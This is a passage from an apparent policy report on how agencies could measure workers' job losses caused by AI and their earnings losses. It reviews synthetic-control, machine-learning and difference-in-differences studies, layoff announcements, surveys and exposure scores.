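An agency could compare the premiums of a worker's old and new employers as soon as the worker started a new job, but this would capture the loss only if premiums explained nearly all of it. By the American estimates, the comparison would miss at least three-quarters of the loss. In Washington, it would show a loss of about $900 a year for a worker earning $60,000, when the actual loss is about $9,000. It would also show no loss for most of the 70 percent of workers who moved to an employer with a similar or higher premium.

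An agency that has measured the full loss could still use the premium to help explain it. Fallick and colleagues found that displaced workers who spent time without work tended to move to lower-paying firms, while those who spent little or no time without work had no earnings loss on average. But the method assumes that each employer's premium stays constant. If AI lowered the pay of claims processors at every insurer, one who moved between insurers would take a pay cut that the premiums could not explain.

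### The average and the worst losses

A published average may describe very few of the people it covers. Hanushek and colleagues studied 15,500 workers displaced when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. Instead of estimating one loss for the whole group, they estimated a loss for each person in four steps:

1. They found workers whose firms had not closed and who had the same sex, education, broad industry and detailed occupation as the displaced worker.
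2. From these, they kept the 20 whose earnings over the previous five years were closest to his.
3. They gave each of the 20 a weight, so that their weighted average matched his past earnings, age and firm size as closely as possible. The weights add up to one, and some are zero.
4. They subtracted the weighted average from his actual earnings in each year after the closure.

A synthetic control is a combination of other workers, weighted so that their average earnings before the displacement match the displaced worker's. Suppose the displaced worker earned €48,000 and two equally weighted comparison workers earned €50,000 and €46,000, which also average €48,000. Three years later, the comparison workers earn €52,000 and €48,000. Their average, €50,000, is the displaced worker's counterfactual, an estimate of what he would have earned without the displacement. If he earns €40,000, his loss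 that year is €10,000.

One of the closed firms installed and repaired heating and air conditioning. In the third year after it closed, its 30 displaced workers earned about 38 percent less on average than before. About a third had suffered sharp losses immediately, while others soon earned at least as much as their synthetic controls.

In the whole sample, too, a few catastrophic losses pulled up the average. Workers lost an average of 1.26 years of former pay over five years, but the most common loss was only 0.28 years, or about three months, and 3,631 people (23 percent) earned more than their synthetic controls.

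People who lost the most also took longer to settle. Hanushek and colleagues compared the quarter of people with the largest losses to the quarter with the smallest. Only about 40 percent of the high-loss group moved straight to a new firm, and people in that group kept changing employers and occupations for years. Nearly everyone in the low-loss group found a new employer at once, and after the first year fewer than 10 percent a year changed firms again.

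The method could exaggerate the spread of losses because a synthetic control can't predict one person's career exactly, so some apparent gains and losses are errors. Hanushek and colleagues treat the overall distribution as reliable, but not the estimate for any individual. They reran the analysis on small subsamples and tested the method on workers who had not been displaced, and concluded that chance does not explain the spread.

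The other feature is that people who became self-employed or took government jobs stay in the sample with zero earnings, so a successful freelancer could count as a catastrophic loss. That can't explain all of the worst cases, because people in the worst-hit quarter who did have jobs were paid about 60 percent less than their synthetic controls.

### Predicting who loses most

Hanushek and colleagues conclude that workers' characteristics only weakly predict how much they will lose. Together, education, age, sex, citizenship, occupation, place and the firm that closed explained 17 percent of the variation in losses. Workers with no qualification beyond school lost 1.9 years of pay on average and university graduates lost 0.8, but many people in both groups lost almost nothing.

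Athey and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They studied about 180,000 Swedish workers displaced between 1997 and 2014, using a machine learning method called a generalized random forest. The method splits workers by one characteristic at a time, such as age above or below 50, and chooses the split that produces the largest difference in losses. It repeats this within each group, builds 2,000 such sets of splits from random parts of the data and combines them to predict each person's loss. Athey and colleagues tested the predictions only on closures that the method had not used to make them.

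The tenth of workers predicted to fare worst lost 46 percent of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth predicted to fare best lost 5.9 percent. Over seven years, the two groups lost 1.98 and 0.36 years of their former pay. The program also ranked the groups correctly for people displaced in 2015 and 2016, after its data ended. Older workers, less educated workers, and people in routine jobs, in manufacturing or in sparsely populated areas tended to lose more.

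The two papers mostly do not conflict, because they address different questions. Characteristics can predict large differences between groups while leaving most of the differences between individuals unexplained. Suppose half of displaced workers belong to a group that loses 2 years of pay on average and half to a group that loses 0.4. Each group's average is 0.8 years from the overall average of 1.2, so the variance between groups is 0.8², or 0.64. If individual losses within each group have a standard deviation of 1.8 years, the variance within groups is 1.8², or 3.24. Group membership therefore explains 0.64 / 3.88, or 16 percent, of the total variance, although one group loses five times as much as the other on average.

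Hanushek and colleagues applied the forest method to their German data, following the Swedish procedure. The tenth of workers it ranked worst lost 47 percent of their earnings in the first year, and the tenth it ranked best lost 11 percent, much as in Sweden. When they ranked workers by their individual estimates instead, the results ranged from an 83 percent loss to an 18 percent gain. But that ranking can't be used to predict losses, because it depends on what happened after the closure and reflects luck and estimation error.

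The papers still differ on policy. Hanushek and colleagues doubt that programmes aimed at particular types of worker will reach those who need help most. Athey and colleagues think that targeting workers by a combination of characteristics can work reasonably well. Their best rule using two characteristics gives priority to older workers in routine occupations. The records Athey and colleagues use hold more information about workers and local job markets than the German ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

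Workers' characteristics are good enough for choosing which groups to report separately in an indicator, but they are a poor basis for assuming that any particular member of a group has suffered a large loss.

### Statistics to publish

To describe the distribution, an agency first needs a cumulative loss for each worker, measured in years of former pay:

*L*ᵢ = Σₛ (*C*ᵢₛ − *Y*ᵢₛ) / *B*ᵢ

*C*ᵢₛ is worker *i*'s counterfactual earnings in year *s* after the job loss, *Y*ᵢₛ is the worker's actual earnings, including zeros, and *B*ᵢ is the worker's former yearly pay. Hanushek and colleagues calculate *B*ᵢ from the three years before the closure. An AI indicator should use earlier years, because pay often falls before a layoff. The sum runs over the first five years, without discounting.

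The agency can then calculate five statistics for each cohort of *N* displaced workers.

| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | Σᵢ *L*ᵢ / *N* |
| Median loss | The middle value of *L*ᵢ |
| Severe-loss share | Number of workers with *L*ᵢ > 1, divided by *N* |
| Excess severe-loss share | Severe-loss share of displaced workers minus that of comparison workers |
| Concentration | Losses of the worst-hit fifth, divided by all losses, with gains counted as zero |

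Losing one year's pay over five years is the same as losing 20 percent of earnings every year. The period has to stay fixed, because someone who loses 15 percent a year would not reach a full year's pay in losses within five years but would pass it in the seventh.

The next table compares two hypothetical cohorts of ten workers. In cohort A, the five-year losses are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 and 4.0 years of pay, where a negative number is a gain. In cohort B, every worker loses 0.9 years of pay.

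| | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Median loss | 0.35 years | 0.9 years |
| Severe-loss share | 20% | 0% |
| Concentration | 74% | 20% |

The two cohorts have the same mean loss, but two people in cohort A have severe losses, while ten in cohort B have moderate ones. The severe-loss share is also misleading on its own. It is 0 percent in cohort B despite those moderate losses, and it would jump to 100 percent if each worker lost 1.1 years instead of 0.9. Reports should always include the mean and the median beside it.

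The excess share corrects for people who would have fallen behind anyway. The agency also builds a synthetic control for each comparison worker and calculates that worker's loss in the same way. If 24 percent of displaced workers and 4 percent of comparison workers fall more than a year's pay behind, the excess is 20 percentage points. The subtraction also removes some of the error from imperfect synthetic controls, because the same kind of error affects both groups.

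These shares need large samples. With 500 displaced workers and a severe-loss share of 20 percent, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 points at 90 percent confidence. With 40 workers, roughly the number of highly AI-exposed people in one round of the displaced worker survey, it would be about 10 points. Wage records cover enough people to report several groups separately, as long as the agency defines the groups by traits recorded before the job loss, such as age and old occupation. Grouping workers by whether they found a new job would bring back the selection problem that affects hourly pay.

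## Deciding which job losses to attribute to AI

An agency that knows how much displaced workers lose still has to work out how many of them lost their jobs because of AI. Suppose an insurer lays off 30 claims processors after buying software that reads claims. It had hired too many people and would have cut 10 of those jobs anyway, so AI caused 20 of the losses. But nobody can identify the 20 people who would still have their jobs, because the insurer never had to choose the 10 it would have laid off without the software.

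Researchers have four kinds of evidence to work with, and each would give a different account of this insurer.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it would record here |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' stated reasons | Announced cuts that the employer links to AI | 30 if the announcement mentions AI, otherwise none |
| Workers' own reports | People who believe AI cost them a job | Anything from none to 30 |
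| Exposure comparisons | Extra job loss in occupations that AI could affect | Only a national average for occupations like claims processing |
| Adoption records | Differences between employers that use AI and those that don't | 20, if similar insurers without the software cut 10 jobs in every 100 |

### What employers announce

The count of AI job cuts in the news comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the year's total so far to 142,393, about 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months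 of 2025.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers had cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), but for only 8,688 over the next three months. AI's share of announced cuts then rose from 3 percent in October to 28 percent in November.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of that jump. The company said in November that it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Employers in Ohio, where it is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the count includes the whole plan, it records in one month job cuts that will happen over several years. Some of those jobs may end when people retire, which would displace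 no one.

Employers make most layoffs without announcing them. Challenger counted 692,510 announced cuts from all causes in the first eleven months of 2026. If layoffs still run at the 9 million a quarter that Davis and von Wachter estimated for 2011, announced cuts are about 2 percent of them.

Employers also have reasons to misstate the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they are making because of poor results, cost-cutting or earlier overhiring. The insurer would look better run if it attributed all 30 layoffs to new technology than if it admitted that 10 resulted from its own mistake.

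Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because it could upset staff and customers. A law requiring them to report AI layoffs would give some of them another reason to cite a different cause. An employer that lets software take over the work of people who leave has no layoffs to announce. People can check an employer's claim that AI caused layoffs, but they have no statement to check when the employer doesn't mention AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI washing or underreporting is the larger error.

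### What workers report

For *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Dixon (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans. At the start of August 2026, YouGov asked them whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". About 3 percent said yes, and between 3 and 4 percent weren't sure.

Everyone in the sample had a job, so the survey missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking. These people likely have the largest earnings losses.

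Errors in the other direction may be larger. The 3 percent represents about 38 people, and when an event is rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones. Suppose 1 percent of workers had lost a job to AI, and 2 percent of the others said yes because they misread the question or wrongly suspected AI. The survey would show about 3 percent, and about two-thirds of the yes answers would be wrong.

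Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a summer 2025 poll of 139 people who had lost a job in the past year. Of these, 4 percent said AI had replaced their role, 9 percent said AI had reduced the need for it, and 14 percent didn't know. The 13 percent who blamed AI come to about 18 people, and Verasight gives the poll a margin of error of 10 points.

The number is much higher when a survey also asks about people the respondent knows. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. If 3 percent of people had lost a job to AI and the losses were spread at random, a group of ten people would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them, which is close to the poll's result. But a 1 percent rate would give the same chance for a group of about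 30. Without knowing how many people respondents had in mind, nobody can turn the 27 percent into a rate.

The next table puts the employer and worker figures on a common scale.

| Evidence | Result | Rough number of AI job losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts citing AI, 2025 | 54,836 | 55,000 |
| Announced cuts citing AI, January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 155,000 |
| Verasight, 2025 | 13% of people who had lost a job | 320,000 |
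| Dixon, 2026 | 3% of workers since 2023 | 1.4 million |

According to the official survey, employers displace about 2.5 million people each year, and the third row is 13 percent of that number. The last row is 3 percent of about 166 million workers, divided by the three years and seven months that the question covered.

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 25. The 1.4 million figure is hard to believe because it would mean that AI caused more than half of all displacement, while only about one in eight people who lost jobs blamed AI in 2025. The official survey misses some displaced workers, but probably too few to explain that gap. Counts of announced cuts are almost certainly too low, but they may still show whether the number of people displaced by AI is rising.

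Workers' reports also depend on what workers can see. If the insurer loses customers to a rival that uses AI, its claims processors will probably say, correctly, that there was too little work.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

Researchers can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by checking whether workers in AI-exposed occupations have done worse than others since AI arrived. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, published a comparison of this kind. It had these steps:

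1. Give each occupation an exposure score.
2. Form two groups of workers. One was the quarter of workers with the highest scores, and the other was the 30 percent whose occupations scored zero.
3. Choose an outcome. The company used unemployment in the monthly household survey, because unemployed people report their last occupation.
4. Average each group's unemployment rate before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
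5. Subtract the unexposed group's change from the exposed group's change.
6. Calculate the margin of error.

Steps 4 and 5 are the difference-in-differences calculation used for earnings losses:

effect = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

*E* is unemployment in the exposed group, *U* is unemployment in the unexposed group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. In a hypothetical case where unemployment rose from 2.8 to 3.5 percent among exposed workers and from 5.5 to 5.9 percent among unexposed workers, the estimated effect would be 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 percentage points. In the real data, Anthropic found a small increase that it could not distinguish from zero.

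As with earnings losses, the method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. But the exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average than the unexposed group, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. Anything that affects well-paid graduates differently from unexposed workers such as cooks and lifeguards will change the gap.

One remedy is to compare occupations with similar workforces. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does this and finds no significant change in employment or unemployment over three years in the occupations whose exposure rose more. The paper repeats the comparison as a placebo test for a period before ChatGPT, when the effect should be zero, and none of the placebo estimates is significant. In the AI period, average hourly pay rose by about 2 percent in the occupations whose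 exposure rose more, but this was because the mix of workers changed, not because individual workers got raises.

Comparing employment in exposed and unexposed jobs overstates losses when displaced workers move from one group to the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 jobs, and 50 displaced claims processors find unexposed work in warehouses. Employment falls 5 percent in the exposed group and rises 5 percent in the other, so the comparison shows a 10-point gap although only 5 percent of the exposed jobs have gone. Meng and Chen (2026) warn about this kind of exaggeration in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Comparing unemployment would instead show no harm, because all 50 people have jobs, even if the jobs are badly paid.

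Exposure comparisons also miss any harm that falls on both groups equally. If AI raised unemployment by one percentage point in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

The strongest challenge to these comparisons is about their starting date. Using monthly records for each state and broad occupation, Frank and colleagues divided the number of people receiving unemployment benefits by the number employed in that occupation. They call the result unemployment risk, which is roughly a worker's chance of receiving benefits in a given month.

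The risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In most of the exposed occupations, risk levelled off or fell after the release, although AI was spreading quickly.

Suppose the gap between the two groups was 4 points at the end of 2021, 3 points when ChatGPT came out and 2.5 points two years later. A researcher who compares the first and last figures will report that AI raised relative unemployment by 1.5 points. But two-thirds of that increase happened before ChatGPT came out, and the remaining half-point could be a continuation of the same trend.

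Frank and colleagues point to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising eight months before ChatGPT's release. The period after the release appeared to have a large and highly significant effect when they left interest rates out, but it had no significant effect of its own when they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others.

The evidence is strong enough to reject November 2022 as a clean starting point, but weaker as proof that AI did little harm. Interest rates rose at almost the same time as AI use spread, so it is hard to separate their effects. Meng and Chen cite a note by the Stanford researchers who study payroll records, which found that, on its measure, exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others. Most unemployed people never claim benefits, and the claims data have only 22 broad occupational groups, which could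 hide problems in narrower ones. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release. The records also end in October 2025, before the more capable AI systems of 2026.

A fall in interest rates would help test whether high rates or AI caused the deterioration, because exposed occupations should then recover faster than others only if high rates were the cause. Anyone looking for signs of AI in unemployment claims, as California's tracker does, should show several years of data from before 2022.

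### What AI could do and what people use it for

Researchers must also choose between theoretical exposure, which measures what AI could do, and observed exposure, which measures what people already do with it. The usual theoretical score gives a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, half a point if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

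Anthropic combines that score with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude carries out on its own get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half weight. An occupation's score also depends on how much time its workers spend on each task.

The claims processor has a theoretical exposure of 0.6 because AI could perform six of his ten tasks. If each task takes a tenth of his time, and Claude users have automated two of the six and use Claude as an assistant for another, which counts as half, his observed exposure is 2.5 / 10, or 0.25.

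The two measures differ widely. Language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33 percent. It is 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry workers. Observed exposure seems to be the better predictor of employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth through 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure, while the theoretical score on its own shows no such relationship. But this is a comparison with a forecast, not with actual employment, and news about AI may have influenced the forecasters.

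Observed exposure also depends on whose AI use researchers measure. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that people in computer and mathematical jobs account for 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. A low exposure score may therefore mean that few people in an occupation use Claude, even if AI could do much of their work.

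Changing only the usage data behind the observed score alters the estimated effect on employment. With the earliest consumer data, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had lost 0.12 points of employment since 2022. With the latest consumer data, the loss was 0.22 points, and with data from business customers, the estimate changed sign. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the actual workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent with Claude data and by 42 percent with Microsoft Copilot data.

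Usage data are also a weak measure of displacement because they describe people who still have the work and use AI to do it. A claims processor who has been laid off does not appear in them. In a hypothetical exercise, Yin and Ogut used a usage-based ranking to distribute a $10 billion retraining fund, and 39 percent of the money went to occupations that the adjusted ranking did not identify as exposed.

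An agency should choose its AI exposure scores before it looks at the job figures, keep those versions fixed, and publish results for at least one theoretical score and one based on observed AI use. Replacing a score whenever new usage data appear could change the measured effect of AI even if the job figures stayed the same.

### Linking adoption to wage records

An exposure score can't show whether a worker's employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistical agency to ask workers directly, surveying 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, software developers, accountants and customer support staff. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited responded, from 7,000 workplaces. The agency linked each person's answers to monthly tax records of their earnings, hours and occupation up to December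 2024.

Researchers compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and found no effect on earnings, hours or wages. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users and people who reported large time savings showed no effect either.

In Denmark, employers that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at the same rates as those that did not. Young workers' employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, much as the Stanford payroll study found in the United States, but it fell no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Researchers who compared occupations only by their exposure might have attributed that decline to AI.

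This is the best design of the four because it measures AI use directly and takes pay from official records. But an average effect of 2 percent could hide severe harm to a few people. The average would be the same if one worker in 20 lost 40 percent of his pay and the rest lost nothing. The workplace results make that unlikely, because employers that encouraged AI did not lose more staff than other employers.

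In the comparison group, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had still used them at work, and encouragement only roughly doubled that share. The workplace comparison therefore measures the effect of additional AI use, which is smaller than the total effect of AI.

Competition could also distort a comparison of layoffs at firms that use AI and firms that don't. If insurers that use AI win customers from those that don't, the layoffs happen at the insurers without AI, and adoption appears to protect jobs.

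The results also come from a period when most people used chatbots as assistants. Companies now run AI agents that carry out whole tasks, and a Danish result from 2024 can't show how those agents affect employment. The same method could measure this if the agency repeated the survey every year and asked whether the employer had fully automated any tasks.

### What a null result rules out

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Most of the studies above support her view. But a null result only means that any effect was too small for the study to detect, and the smallest detectable effect varies between studies.

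Anthropic estimates that its comparison could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers. It would therefore detect a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double that group's rate from 3 to 6 percent.

A smaller shock could still be serious. The most exposed quarter of the labour force is about 43 million people, so a 1-point rise in its unemployment rate means about 430,000 more unemployed people at any time. If each of them spends four months without work, employers would have to displace about 1.3 million extra people a year to produce that rise. All the estimates in the earlier table except Dixon's are well below that, so the comparison would probably miss job losses of the size they suggest.

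It would also miss harm in a narrow group. Ahn and Carollo found a 1.4-point rise in unemployment among about 4 percent of the labour force, which comes to only about 0.2 points when spread over the most exposed quarter of workers. The two studies use different scores and dates, but their results may not conflict.

Meng and Chen calculate which effects the null results on employment rule out. They start from surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use. In the worst case, which they call full conversion, employers cut an hour of employment for every hour saved. That would mean roughly 14,000 to 22,000 fewer jobs per million workers.

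They then re-estimated an employment comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale. Employment had grown 1.3 percent faster in the more exposed occupations than in the others, but the margin of error was from 5.0 percent slower to 7.6 percent faster. Under their assumptions about how much more the exposed group uses AI, full conversion would have slowed that group's growth by roughly 4.6 percent, which the data can't rule out.

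| Comparison | Largest employment loss per unit of AI time that fits the data | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Design by the economist Bharat Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

A null result excludes full conversion only if the middle number is below the one on the right, and neither middle number is. One version of the Budget Lab comparison did exclude full conversion in an earlier run with 499 random simulations, but it no longer did with almost 2 million, so the result is close.

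The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen estimate that it rises less than a quarter as steeply, though with a wide margin of error. If their estimate is right, the exposed and unexposed groups differ less in their AI use than assumed, and the null results rule out even less.

None of this is evidence that full conversion is happening. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. But a government would be wrong to read "no significant effect" as "no job losses", and Meng and Chen's numbers make that mistake easy to avoid. The government should publish the largest number of job losses that the data allow next to the estimate.

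### When the cause matters

There is a good case for measuring all displacement, whatever its cause. The insurer's 30 claims processors face the same job market whether they are among the 20 whom AI displaced or the 10 who would have gone anyway. A programme that helps only workers displaced by AI would have to pick out those 20, and no evidence could show which ones they are.

Financial incentives would also distort the reasons people give for layoffs. If the government taxed employers for AI layoffs, they would stop mentioning AI, and if it paid extra benefits to people displaced by AI, workers and employers would mention it more. A count of everyone who lost a job they had held for at least three years would not depend on the stated reason.

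But some decisions depend on the cause of the job losses. If high interest rates are holding down hiring of claims processors, the jobs may come back when rates fall, and income support until then could be enough. If software has taken over the work, the same people may need to train for another occupation. A government that wants AI-using companies to pay for that training has to know roughly how much of the displacement they caused.

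The total can also hide a change in why jobs are cut. Announced job cuts fell 41 percent in the first eleven months of 2026, while cuts that employers attributed to AI rose 160 percent. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons, but an official who looked only at the total would have missed a rise worth investigating.

These decisions need an estimate for a group, which is easier to produce than a judgment about whether AI caused each worker's job loss. Suppose employers displace 100,000 people from occupations highly exposed to AI in a year, and comparisons with similar occupations and with employers that don't use AI suggest that between 10,000 and 40,000 of them would have kept their jobs without AI. The government could use that range to set a training budget or a levy, and offer help to all 100,000.

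## How much workers lose when technology displaces them

An agency could estimate the total earnings lost to AI displacement by multiplying its estimate of the number of workers displaced by the average loss among all displaced workers. That total would be too low if people who lose jobs to technology lose more than other displaced workers, and research on earlier technologies suggests that they usually do. Studies that compare them with workers who kept their jobs measure the whole loss, while studies that compare them with workers displaced for other reasons measure only the extra loss that comes with technology.

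### When an occupation's skills change

Technology can hurt displaced workers even in occupations that are not shrinking. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured each occupation's exposure to technological change as the rise between 2007 and 2017 in the share of its online job advertisements that asked for computer or software skills.

Architects had the largest rise. Suppose an architect has used the same design program for 15 years. His employer is happy with it, so his pay holds up until the firm closes. The firms that are hiring want people who know newer software, so he takes a lower-paid job in another occupation.

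Braxton and Taska matched these scores to the displaced worker survey, so everyone in the comparison had lost a job. The table shows how outcomes differ when an occupation's computer requirements rise one standard deviation faster than average. The earnings figure is based on 6,742 people who had found new jobs.

| After the job loss | Difference |
|---|---|
| Earnings in the new job | 3.4% lower |
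| Chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation | 14.6 points higher |
| Time without work | Less than a day longer |
| Chance of having a job on the survey date | 0.5 points higher |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero, so the extra loss would not have shown up in the reemployment rate or the length of the job search. The extra loss was about the same for people who found work within seven weeks as for people who took longer. Braxton and Taska conclude that these workers' skills had fallen behind before they lost their jobs. Age, sex and education made almost no difference.

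Braxton and Taska used Social Security records to follow earnings for longer than the survey allows, comparing 8,000 people laid off between 2007 and 2015 with 166,000 people who had not been laid off. The present value of the five-year loss was about $24,700 for someone whose occupation had not changed and $40,900 for someone whose occupation had changed by the average amount. These losses equal roughly half and nine-tenths of the $46,900 a year that the laid-off workers had earned on average.

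The gap between those two figures is uncertain because computer requirements rose in every broad occupational group, which puts the case behind the $24,700 estimate at the edge of the data. The sample also excludes anyone who earned almost nothing in every year after the layoff, so both figures understate the losses.

Braxton and Taska's best-known result is that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. In their simulated labour market, displaced workers lose 7.6 percent of their earnings when technology advances at its usual pace and 4.2 percent when it stands still, a difference equal to 45 percent of the larger loss. This estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it deserves less weight than the measured differences between displaced workers.

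The size of the effect also varies over time. When Braxton and Taska repeated the survey analysis for 1982 to 2000, using newspaper advertisements, the extra loss was 1.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in the original analysis.

### Technology that replaces work and technology that changes it

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, then compared the wording of the tasks with that of major patents. They classified a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones.

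They then followed individual workers in Social Security records from 1978 to 2016, comparing them with people who had similar characteristics and past earnings but worked in other combinations of occupation and industry. For example, if health insurers patented software that reads claims and car insurers did not, the method would compare claims processors in the two industries.

Labour-saving technology lowered the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers of all ages and education levels. More than half of the average loss came from what Kogan and colleagues call job destruction, which they identify when a worker changes employers and their earnings fall sharply. This definition partly determines the result, because it excludes displaced workers who soon matched their old pay.

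Labour-augmenting technology raised employment in the affected jobs, and new entrants earned more, but the people already doing those jobs earned somewhat less, especially if they were older or better paid. Total pay in these occupations rose, so an agency that tracked only that measure would have missed these losses.

These results cover everyone in an exposed job, including people who kept it. They show that technology lowers earnings largely through job loss, but they don't give the loss per displaced worker.

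Kogan and colleagues describe European research on robots and other automation as mixed. Humlum (2019) and Bessen and colleagues (2023) found losses among production workers, especially older ones. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that existing workers gained while new entrants lost.

Technology can also lower the pay of the comparison group. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used 18 million American résumés to estimate the lifetime earnings workers could expect from their occupation and local labour market. One more industrial robot per 1,000 workers reduced these expected earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages explained two-thirds of the fall, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations explained the rest. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience had the largest losses.

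Suppose a displaced worker now earns $50,000, a colleague who kept his job earns $58,000, and both would have earned $60,000 without the robots. Comparing their earnings gives a loss of $8,000, but the displaced worker actually lost $10,000.

### Goldman Sachs on four decades of technology

In April 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published estimates of losses over a decade. They used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, to follow more than 20,000 Americans in two groups, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s.

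Mei and Rindels identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980. They counted people who lost jobs in those occupations as technology-displaced, and compared them with people displaced from other occupations and people who were never displaced. Lichtenberg reported that over ten years, technology-displaced workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

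The table applies those gaps to the claims processor, who earned $60,000 and would have had raises of 1 percent a year.

| Worker | Earnings after ten years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | $66,300 | none |
| Displaced from another kind of occupation | $63,300 | $3,000 |
| Technology-displaced | $60,300 | $6,000 |

About half of the $6,000 is the usual cost of displacement, and the other half is the extra loss associated with technology.

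The 10-point gap probably overstates the total loss because its comparison group contains only people who never lost a job, a choice Krolikowski criticised. The 5-point gap avoids that problem because both groups had lost jobs, but people in declining occupations may differ from other displaced workers in ways that would have held back their pay anyway.

To measure the extra loss from technology, an agency needs to compare technology-displaced and other displaced workers in the same data, because averages from separate studies can mislead. Goldman's figure for the technology-displaced is a shortfall of about 10 percent, compared with only about 5 points for other displaced workers in the same data. Carrington and Fallick put the average for all displaced workers at about 10 percent, probably higher than Goldman's 5 points because the samples and methods differ. Comparing their average with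 Goldman's figure for the technology-displaced would suggest that technology adds nothing to the loss.

Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that technology-displaced workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. Their real earnings fell by more than 3 percent when they found one, while the fall for other displaced workers was negligible. The gap in earnings losses grew from about 3 percentage points at the start of the new job to 5 over the decade. Lichtenberg reports that people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, mainly because they bought homes later.

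Among workers displaced by technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest over the decade. Displaced workers who took vocational or technical training within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that advantage may reflect who signs up for training, so a government should not expect the same gain from enrolling everyone.

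### Longer searches or lower pay

Goldman found that technology-displaced workers took a month longer to find jobs, while Braxton and Taska found almost no difference, probably because they studied different occupations. Goldman chose occupations that were losing jobs, whereas Braxton and Taska's exposure measure was virtually unrelated to whether an occupation was growing or shrinking.

A worker from a shrinking occupation has fewer vacancies to apply for, so his search takes longer. If his occupation is changing instead, there are still vacancies, but he may not qualify for them and may move quickly to a lower-paid occupation. AI could shrink some occupations and change others. For example, insurers may need fewer claims processors, while software companies may keep hiring developers but expect them to manage AI agents.

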